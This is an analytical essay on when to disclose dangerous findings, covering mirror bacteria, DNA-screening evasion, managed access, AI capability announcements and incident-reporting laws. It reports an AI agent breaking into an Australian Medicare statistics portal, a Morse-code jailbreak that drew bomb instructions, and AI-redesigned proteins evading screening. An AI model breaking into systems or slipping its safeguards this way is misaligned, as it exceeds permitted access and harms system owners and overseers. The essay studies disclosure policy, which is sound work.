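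The day before the board announced its reversal, the government introduced a policy under which funding agencies review certain dangerous research for possible misuse. If a reviewer spots a risk of misuse in a grant proposal, the researchers can change or drop the experiment. By the time a journal receives the finished paper, several people already know how to do the experiment.

### Warning about mirror life a decade early

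Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

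Nobody could use this information to build a weapon in 2024. The scientists judged that the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least ten years away, and one of them, James Smith, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. But funders could act on the information by refusing grants, governments by writing rules, and researchers working towards mirror life by stopping. Some of the scientists had held creating mirror life as a long-term goal.

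Telling defenders first would have helped little, because they had no fix to prepare. Adamala and colleagues think drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, since nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. The only good defence is for nobody to make mirror bacteria, and researchers are unlikely to give up a project unless they know why they should. *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the threat is avoidable only if it is common knowledge.

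The scientists also published a long technical report on how feasible mirror bacteria are and what harm they might do. A short warning would have revealed less, but it might not have persuaded anyone. Most of the 38 had themselves been sceptical before they examined the evidence.

The warning will still be public when someone can build mirror bacteria, and it could draw an attacker's attention to them. Adamala and colleagues therefore want to keep the bacteria difficult to build. They recommend preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and considering ways to monitor purchases of certain ingredients. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, since some of these may make useful drugs. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) discusses a later workshop on biosafety and biosecurity.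 Early disclosure will have been worth the risk only if governments and funders put effective barriers in place before the technology matures.

### Telling the DNA companies first

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that freely available AI software could redesign hazardous proteins so that these checks no longer caught them reliably.

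The AI software was already public, so secrecy would not have stopped anyone from using it. An attacker would still have had to make a working protein, and the researchers tested their designs only on computers. The few organisations that made the screening tools were best placed to respond. The researchers therefore followed the approach used for software flaws. They worked privately with four DNA companies to test the tools and develop patches. They published the main paper in *Science* in October 2025, after the patches were in use.

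The patched tools caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned sequences that the researchers thought most likely to work. But patches don't help when a customer orders from a company that doesn't screen.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of another way to evade four patched tools. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two did better after being upgraded. But the test used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught in the first study, so it reveals little about the sequences they had missed. All these tools look for resemblance to known hazards, so they would fail to detect a dangerous protein that resembled no known hazard. Current AI software seems largely unable to design such proteins, though it may improve.

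Both papers describe the problem openly, but the researchers put the most sensitive material under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, checks each applicant's identity and purpose before releasing it. The bird flu researchers had no such arrangement in 2012. This case was also easier than theirs, because the companies that most needed the details had already helped with the research.

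### The costs of choosing who may know

Managed access is worthwhile if it excludes enough harm without excluding too much good. In an invented example, honest researchers would produce benefits worth B = 500 if everyone could use a dataset, and attackers would do harm worth H = 600 on average. Publishing it is worth −100, and withholding it from everyone is worth 0. If a gatekeeper lets through a share a of the benefits and a share b of the harm, managed access is worth

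aB − bH.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the value is +150. If slow checks and long forms drive away half the honest use, a falls to 0.5 and the value falls to −50, which is worse than releasing nothing.

A leak would give attackers the data too. Suppose the original figures hold, but there is a chance ℓ that someone immediately posts everything online. Managed access is then worth 150(1 − ℓ) − 100ℓ. If ℓ is above 60%, this value is negative and withholding the data would be better, though managed access still beats publication unless a leak is certain.

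Checking credentials doesn't reliably exclude people who intend harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would have passed almost any such check. Managed access can still deter some malicious insiders by recording who has the data, but it is better at excluding outsiders.

Restricting information also keeps it from people who might have used it or found mistakes in it. American secrecy about carbon affected Britain as well as Germany. According to Weart, British physicists came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice for a reactor, partly because French scientists who had fled to Britain preferred heavy water. Park and colleagues think Fermi's encouraging figure for carbon came from errors in his experiment, since his team got a higher one when they repeated the measurement in 1942. Because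 the result was secret, outside physicists couldn't check it. The 2026 paper on DNA screening identifies each tool only by a number, so a company choosing between them can't learn from the paper which performed best.

Delay can do less harm. The bird flu papers appeared about half a year after the board first objected, and no pandemic began in the meantime. But the researchers' voluntary pause in their experiments, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year.

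Withholding research can reveal that it exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. Scientific Russia, a science news site, reports that he correctly inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and Soviet spies were reporting on the Western work anyway. Secrecy can also come late. Fouchier had described his bird flu results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board's advice and the plan to redact the papers.

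### Sorting biological data by risk

Some researchers now want to control access to data that could help AI models design dangerous viruses. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield and colleagues propose restrictions on a narrow set of data about pathogens, with stricter rules for riskier data. They would keep almost all other biological data open and have governments review the restrictions regularly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) explains that controlling data might help because computing power and code are already widely available, so data may be one of the few ingredients that a would-be attacker can't easily get.

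That argument is strongest for data nobody has collected yet. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that even if a developer carefully leaves data out of a model, other people can retrain the model on that data if it remains online. Jaspreet Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where no one can track who downloads it. She also said developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess.

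NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes also controlling access to the AI tools. It sorts them by risk and suggests how to decide whether a user is legitimate. Managing access also lets a provider see how people use a tool, which a one-time check before granting access would not. The two proposals work best together, because someone who can't use a restricted tool might otherwise build a similar one from open data.

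In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026), Jon Judd of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium complains that American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems. Judd presents managed access, which restricts data to approved researchers, as part of the remedy. Such a system might also help those researchers if it made data easier to find and combine, though it would be expensive to build.

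Critics mostly accept that some data needs protection but question how the rules would work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) raises doubts about academic incentives and the cost of running managed access. Scientists who make people apply to use a tool may get fewer users and citations, while the benefit of the restriction goes to everyone else. Funders could change this by paying for checks on applicants and counting restricted releases as publications, much as Breit's committee promised physicists credit for papers it held back. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing.

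Access rules can also cover more data than the original risk justifies. In December 2025 the US NIH, which funds medical research, proposed requiring controlled access for specified types of data about study participants. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objected that the draft treated all these types alike and applied standards designed for national security to data that mostly posed no such threat. It asked for tiers of control based on risk. The NIH proposal concerns privacy more than pathogens, but the same objection would apply to a rule that covered all data on viruses. Jaime Yassif of NTI says it is still unclear how broad the controls on biological data would have to be to stop malicious users.

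A narrow rule could still cause serious delay in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the data proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists posted the new coronavirus's genome online on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled its vaccine's design two days later. Thousands of laboratories then had an urgent use for the data, and few people could have misused it quickly. An exemption for outbreaks would prevent this delay if someone could invoke it within hours, before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

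## Who should be told what dangerous things AI systems can do?

Anyone who read the full bird flu papers learned both that the virus could spread between ferrets and how to make it do so. AI developers can more easily share one piece of information without the others. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. It could publish the model's score on a hacking test, explain how testers got that score, let outsiders use the model, warn a hospital that the model has broken into its computers, or publish the research that made the model capable of this. Each of these could be useful to different people.

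| | Developers | Governments | Operators of exposed systems | The public | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Compare their own models and add safeguards | Decide whether to test, warn or intervene | Speed up repairs, without knowing which matter most | Press for rules | Learn which model is worth getting |
| Method behind the score | Look for the same ability in their own models | Repeat the test | Little, unless they run AI models themselves | Check the claim, if they have the expertise | Draw the ability out of a model they already have |
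| Access to the model | Study it and fix their own software | Test the developer's claims | Search their own systems for flaws | Use it for ordinary work | Carry out attacks |
| Notice of an incident | Look for similar behaviour in their own models | Investigate and warn others | Close the hole and check for damage | Judge the developer | Use the same hole, if it is still open |
| Research that speeds up AI development | Build more capable models, and perhaps safer ones | Plan for faster progress | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Little, without computing power and engineers |

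### Scores and the methods behind them

An attacker can learn from a high score that a model is worth stealing or tricking, but not how to get the dangerous behaviour out of it. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities drawn from a conference with participants from 11 countries. A company or country that finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may want to warn even its competitors, so that they can help reduce the risk. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from the system could be sensitive to share.

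A method for getting past an AI system's safeguards can be very short. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system was released. The developer needed to know about the Morse code to fix the problem, but the public could have learned that the safeguards had failed without learning how.

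If a team withholds its testing method, nobody else can check the score. A low score may mean that the model is safe or that the team didn't try very hard. Song and colleagues say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, so a low score from an undisclosed method is weak evidence of safety. They suggest letting outside auditors test models through secure systems. Ideally, the auditor couldn't see the model's parameters and the developer couldn't see exactly which tests the auditor ran. This would keep a sensitive method private while giving the public an independent result, though somebody would still have to decide which auditors to trust.

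### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried to separate these kinds of information when it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It described the model's abilities and published samples of its writing, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime, it gave a few research groups early access.

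These groups could measure the risk. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. The small difference suggested that releasing the full model would add little to the risk OpenAI had already accepted in August. OpenAI also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model did little to prepare other people. Researchers could study machine-written text, but readers had no reliable way to recognise it. OpenAI also couldn't control how long the delay lasted. In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, so we can learn little from it about how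 to release a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

### What OpenAI announced about Astra

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, would reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

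On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and said paying ChatGPT users and business customers would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through a programme called Daybreak, much as Anthropic had given defenders early access through Project Glasswing.

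The first release therefore came 27 days after the public's first warning and two days after the confirmation. Organisations in Verizon's report took a median of 43 days to finish a fix. OpenAI's warning also didn't identify any particular flaw, so a hospital could only make general preparations.

Governments had already told operators how to prepare. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends installing fixes promptly, removing unnecessary services, replacing or isolating old systems and preparing for incidents. In Australia, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns government bodies to expect a "vulnerability storm". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australian officials don't think agencies need the most advanced models to stay protected.

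This advice is the same whether a model's cyber capability is Critical or one level lower. The announcement probably changed no decisions for operators who were already following the advice or couldn't afford to, and so had little value to them. It may have helped some security managers get money for repairs they had wanted for years.

The announcement was more useful to other developers, which could expect their own models to reach the same level, and to governments, which could ask to test Astra. Attackers learned that Astra was worth stealing or tricking into answering. OpenAI could do the most with its test results, because it could secure the model and limit who used its full capabilities. Publishing the level while restricting the capability was sensible, but it protects people only if determined attackers can't get past the public version's refusals.

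### The Medicare break-in

A warning about a specific security flaw in a specific system is much easier to act on. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, first heard about the break-in nearly three months later, from OpenAI.

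The dates below are in Australian time, so the break-in is on 19 June although it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
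| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears | 92 |

OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before reporting it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

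Services Australia could act on the information. By 14 September, its staff were strengthening the portal's security, a day before they confirmed the flaw. With an earlier warning, they could presumably have started in August. Until they started, anyone else who found the flaw might have used it.

OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, an address for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day, so nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. A phone call to Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre might have saved a day and a half.

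A law requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them would have removed most of the 29 days, but none of the first 54, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period. OpenAI has since said it is spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025 and that OpenAI will monitor new models more closely during training.

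The delay doesn't seem to have caused much harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or that it had kept its access. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effects on privacy minor. But OpenAI couldn't have known in August whether someone with worse intentions had already found the security hole, which is a good reason to warn the owner before finishing an investigation.

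It was right to tell Services Australia before the public. The email described a flaw that let anyone run commands on the portal's server through its public interface, without an account or password. Publishing this before the agency had fixed it would have helped attackers. A private warning to the only organisation that can fix a flaw avoids the problem described by Theorem 2, in an earlier section, where advice reaches both sides.

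Once the hole was closed, there was much less reason for secrecy. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It had also confirmed that the agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the break-in. Albanese said companies will have to report such incidents, according to the Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the recommendation was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. Withholding the findings may protect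 the details of weak systems, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the government responded.

### What the law requires

Three laws require, or will soon require, AI developers to report serious incidents, but they apply only to developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers' safety frameworks, summaries of their risk assessments, and an anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027 |
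| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Developers' safety frameworks |
| The EU's AI Act | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary |

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Its definition of a critical incident includes injuries caused by losing control of a model, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that copied health statistics and hurt nobody doesn't clearly fit any of these. The EU's code does cover serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline, but an Australian agency can't count on being warned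 through a report to officials in Brussels. The incident rules in all three laws also direct reports to a public authority, which would then have to warn the organisation whose system had the vulnerability.

SB 53 has a similar gap for capabilities. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the time it releases a new model, and must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. OpenAI's public warning about Astra in August therefore came earlier than SB 53 required.

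A US executive order issued in 2023 went further in one respect by requiring companies to tell the federal government about plans to train very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order did not require companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

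### Can the recipients do anything?

California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to disasters. It could help pass on a warning about an imminent attack on hospitals, but it doesn't specialize in testing AI models, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a developer from using one. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is little threat to a company that spends billions on computing.

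The European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. New York's office has not yet handled an incident report, so nobody knows whether it can recruit people able to judge one.

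Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous system. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that a forthcoming bill would require serious cyberattacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. However, victims can report only the attacks they notice, and Services Australia hadn't noticed this attack.

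Australia plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, with legislation due in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the penalties are meant to be significant. The agencies that receive warnings need money and staff too. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) describes an audit that found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to all 10 of the Australian National Audit Office's recommendations for it. Its response two years later suggests that it could investigate a specific flaw within days, though that is easier than recovering from a major attack.

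Recipients also need time. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, argues that staff should have to report a capability well before it becomes dangerous. If a capability doubles every d months and a recipient needs T months to prepare, the duty to report should begin when the capability reaches

2^(−T/d)

of the dangerous level. For example, ITPro reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling in under five months by February 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and that operators need ten months to prepare. With a doubling time of five months, developers would have to start reporting at a quarter of the dangerous level, or 10 hours. If progress then sped up so that the capability doubled every two and a half months, the same rule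 would give operators only five months.

A report also has to reach someone who can decide what to do. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. CRITIC messages take priority over everything else, so a similar system for AI would need strict rules about what counts as urgent.

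### Giving different people different amounts of detail

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. A risk model estimates the chance of completing each step towards some harm, as the weapons example in an earlier section did.

Participants supported sharing the broad conclusions of such models widely but giving detailed scenarios and estimates only to trusted technical bodies. A bank might need to know that AI has made it much cheaper to impersonate its customers. It probably doesn't need a table showing which frauds succeed most often against which banks, which a criminal could use to choose a target. An agency that tests the banks' defences might need the whole table. Some participants wanted the level of detail to depend on a recipient's security clearance and legal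 responsibilities.

This system, known as tiered disclosure, works only if developers tell the trusted bodies what they know. A developer that reports a danger before anyone has a remedy may face lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Participants suggested protecting people who report in good faith and letting a neutral third party collect the reports. Their example was NASA, the American space agency, which collects aviation safety reports because airlines were reluctant to give them directly to regulators. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies in Australia are likely to get some protection from penalties if they disclose incidents promptly.

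Protection for developers who report incidents should be narrow. If it covered the incident as well as the report, a developer could avoid responsibility for careless testing by reporting the incident quickly. A more reasonable promise is that a prompt report won't itself make the penalty worse.

### The case for telling the public

Tiered disclosure lets officials and companies decide what the public may know, and they have reasons to hide embarrassing information as well as dangerous information. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues argue for openness on the grounds that publicity can make companies behave better. They cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. AI companies also narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent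 audit published those gaps.

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that could affect their business. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much the public can learn from these disclosures. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident.

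Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. AI models did most of the classification, though they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample. The bar for disclosure was low, because a general warning about a type of risk was enough to count.

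These results show that a company can satisfy its investors and still tell the public little about harm to other people. But compulsory public reports can also become less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues note that after American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, so the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

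The public couldn't have repaired the Medicare portal, but they could question the people responsible. Within two weeks of the government's announcement, an OpenAI executive flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry, and within two months the government promised a regulator. Publicity can give a developer a motive to monitor its agents and report incidents sooner. It works less well when nobody can impose a penalty, and Allmendinger and colleagues accept that transparency alone doesn't make a company accountable.

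The public can usually fill this role without learning a dangerous method. After an incident, it needs to know what damage resulted, when the developer found out and whom the developer told. When a system's capabilities are tested, it needs to know the result and who checked it. An independent evaluator may have to see the method. Participants in the workshop on risk models thought that an organisation should not audit a developer it also sells services to.

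### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Some research intended to make AI safer also makes it more useful, and researchers disagree about whether to publish it. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards getting AI systems to do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which attracted money to the field and intensified competition between developers.

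Critics think this left less time to solve harder safety problems. In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that RLHF had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, because developers would have found other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, and that progress would then have come more suddenly. His reply is plausible, but he was defending his own work, and nobody can observe how the field would have developed without RLHF.

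The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, was more cautious and decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private by default. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan favoured publishing most research on how AI models work internally, with exceptions for work that seemed especially likely to speed up AI development. That risk is real, since researchers designing a new kind of language model had used a test based on earlier findings about how existing models copy patterns.

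Few people can directly use research that could make AI models more capable. A criminal who reads about a more efficient way to train a model can't do much without computing power and engineers. A large AI company can use it within weeks, and the same company may be best placed to use it for safety. Managed access, in which a gatekeeper decides who sees the research, is therefore a poor solution. The gatekeeper could easily exclude the criminal, but he isn't the main concern. Giving the research only to the safety teams at large companies wouldn't reliably stop their colleagues from using it to build more capable models.

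A better test for publishing a paper is whether it will speed up safety more than danger. Suppose publication brings a dangerous capability forward by two months and the safeguards against it by six. The safeguards then arrive four months earlier relative to the danger. If the figures were reversed, they would arrive four months later relative to it. Researchers can only guess at such figures, and those who want credit for their work have a reason to guess in favour of publishing. Bringing the capability forward also gives governments less time to pass laws, even if the safeguards keep pace.

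It is easier to decide whether to share safety research when it gives competitors little advantage. Song and colleagues recommend cooperating on this kind of research, such as standards for managing risk and ways to verify what a developer has done. They compare it to aircraft makers sharing safety information while competing to sell planes. A better test for dangerous capabilities fits this description reasonably well, but a training method that makes a model both safer and cheaper to build does not, because it would also help competitors.

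The number of people who can use a paper also grows as computing gets cheaper. In 2019 it cost about $50,000 to reproduce the full version of GPT-2. Five years later the engineer Andrej Karpathy did it for $672.

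## How should someone holding dangerous information decide whom to tell?

Anyone who publishes a dangerous finding has to think about future readers as well as present ones. Because the harm depends on who can act on the information, they can start by listing everyone likely to have it after disclosure, including people who might get it through a leak. They can then judge what each person could do with it and how much of it that person already knows. Based on those judgments, they can decide separately for each person whether to tell them, in how much detail and when.

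### A flaw in hospital pumps

In a hypothetical case, a security researcher finds that anyone on a hospital's wireless network can change the dose an infusion pump gives a patient. The maker needs 60 days to write and test a fix. Hospitals can protect patients today by taking the pumps off the network, but nurses must then enter every dose by hand.

| Holder | What they may already know | What they could do | What to tell them |
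|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | How the pump works | Fix the flaw | Everything, today |
| The regulator | Which hospitals use the pump | Reach those hospitals and press the maker | Enough to check the claim, today |
| Hospitals | How many nurses they can spare | Take the pumps off the network | Which pump is at risk and how to disconnect it, today |
| Patients | Nothing | Ask the staff what they have done | The risk and the remedy, once their hospital has acted |
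| Skilled attackers | Possibly the flaw itself | Find it from a good hint | Nothing |
| Unskilled attackers | Nothing | Run an attack program that someone else has written | Nothing |

If the researcher tells thousands of hospital staff, some of them will pass the news on. Suppose attackers who found the flaw by themselves do 1 unit of harm a day while every pump is on the network. A notice to hospitals would leak, even one without technical details, and raise this to 2 units. Full publication would raise it to 10. Taking a pump off the network stops attacks on it, but if every hospital did this, the extra work and dosing mistakes would cause 0.25 units of harm a day.

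| Who hears today | Share of pumps off the network | Total harm over 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| The maker only | 0% | 60 |
| The maker and hospitals | 80% | 36 |
| Everyone | 90% | 73.5 |

Telling the hospitals is best here because most of them can act. If a share s of the pumps come off the network, the daily harm after a notice is

2(1 − s) + 0.25s,

which is less than 1 only if s is above about 57%. If half the pumps came off, the total would be 67.5, and the researcher would do better to tell only the maker.

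As in coordinated disclosure, the researcher should also give the maker a publication date on the first day. Once the fix is out, she should hold back the technical details until most hospitals have installed it.

### Potency and rarity

People who work on dangerous technologies can't do a calculation like this for everything they write, so Convergence Analysis offers them a quicker test. They first ask how potent the information is, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. If the potency is low, they can share the information without worrying. If it is high, they ask how rare the information is, meaning how few other people have it or soon will.

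Some information is potent but common, such as the fact that nuclear weapons are possible. Convergence Analysis thinks there is no point in hiding it and would control nuclear materials instead. Information that is both potent and rare, such as a new way to engineer a virus, needs more thought. The holder's options include sharing it anyway, sharing only part of it, telling only some people, or dropping the research and destroying the notes.

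The pump flaw is clearly potent. If any competent researcher could find it in a week, it isn't rare, and under the test the finder should turn to practical measures such as getting pumps off the network. That is good advice, but the number of people who know about a flaw doesn't show whether they are defenders or attackers. If hundreds of repair technicians knew about it but no attacker did, publishing it would still help attackers. Convergence Analysis similarly warns that pointing out a published technology to security officials could make its use as a weapon more likely. The test would work better if rarity were estimated separately for defenders and attackers.

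Convergence Analysis also applies the test to helpful information. Information about the value of handwashing is potent but widely known, so providing clean water may do more good than repeating the advice. Similarly, a hospital that has read three warnings about its pumps but has nobody to enter the doses may benefit more from extra staff than from another warning.

The test helps someone decide when to stop and think, but it doesn't show whom to tell, and Convergence Analysis says that it offers few specific guidelines for choosing a response.

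### Is a shared secret a power play?

An online essay, *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, takes nearly the opposite view. It starts from the rules of thumb that two people can't keep a secret forever, and that nothing can be very dangerous if literally everyone knows how it works. It concludes that a secret known to several people, but not to everyone, is "a power play" that makes nobody safer. It therefore argues that anyone who has such a secret, and strongly suspects that someone else does too, must broadcast it after some process of disclosure to their government.

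The first rule is reasonable over decades, but the pump maker needs only 60 days. The essay concedes that other people may care more about the difference between a permanent secret and a long-lasting one. The second rule fails in the pump case. If everyone knew how to change the dose, a hospital with no spare nurses would be no safer, and every visitor with a grudge would know how to harm a patient. SQL injection attacks likewise peaked years after people had publicly described the method.

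Much also depends on how long the process with the government lasts. If it lasted until the fix was ready and the government told the maker on the first day, the rule would hardly differ from coordinated disclosure. If it lasted only a week, attackers would have the details for the remaining 53 days.

The essay's suspicion of people who keep secrets is more convincing than its rule. A maker may want to protect its sales, and a government may want to keep a flaw for its own spies. One reader of the essay rebuilt its argument on different premises: one person can't tell whether a hazard has a remedy, and the authorities who could provide one don't share that person's values. The reader thought responsible disclosure was better than telling nobody or telling everybody. That seems right, because a finder who sets a publication date can get help from a maker or a government without trusting them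 indefinitely.

### When any one of several holders can publish

A finder who decides to wait may not be the only one who knows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases in which each of several well-meaning people can act without the others' consent. Suppose that publishing the details of the pump flaw today would be a mistake, that five researchers know them, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of them does is

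1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

With 20 researchers, the chance that at least one mistakenly publishes would be 88%. None of them has to be reckless or biased, because the decision falls to whoever has the most favorable view of publishing. This figure assumes that they make mistakes independently. If all five researchers relied on the same mistaken report and always erred together, the chance would be only 10%.

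Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If all five researchers had to agree before warning hospitals, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a useful warning would be blocked 41% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent is therefore a poor way to prevent mistakes when silence is also dangerous.

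A majority vote does much better. With the same five researchers, the chance that three or more wrongly favour publishing is about 0.9%. But they have to find one another first, a vote takes time, and someone may take part and then ignore the result. If they let one of them decide for everyone, the chance of a mistake is 10%.

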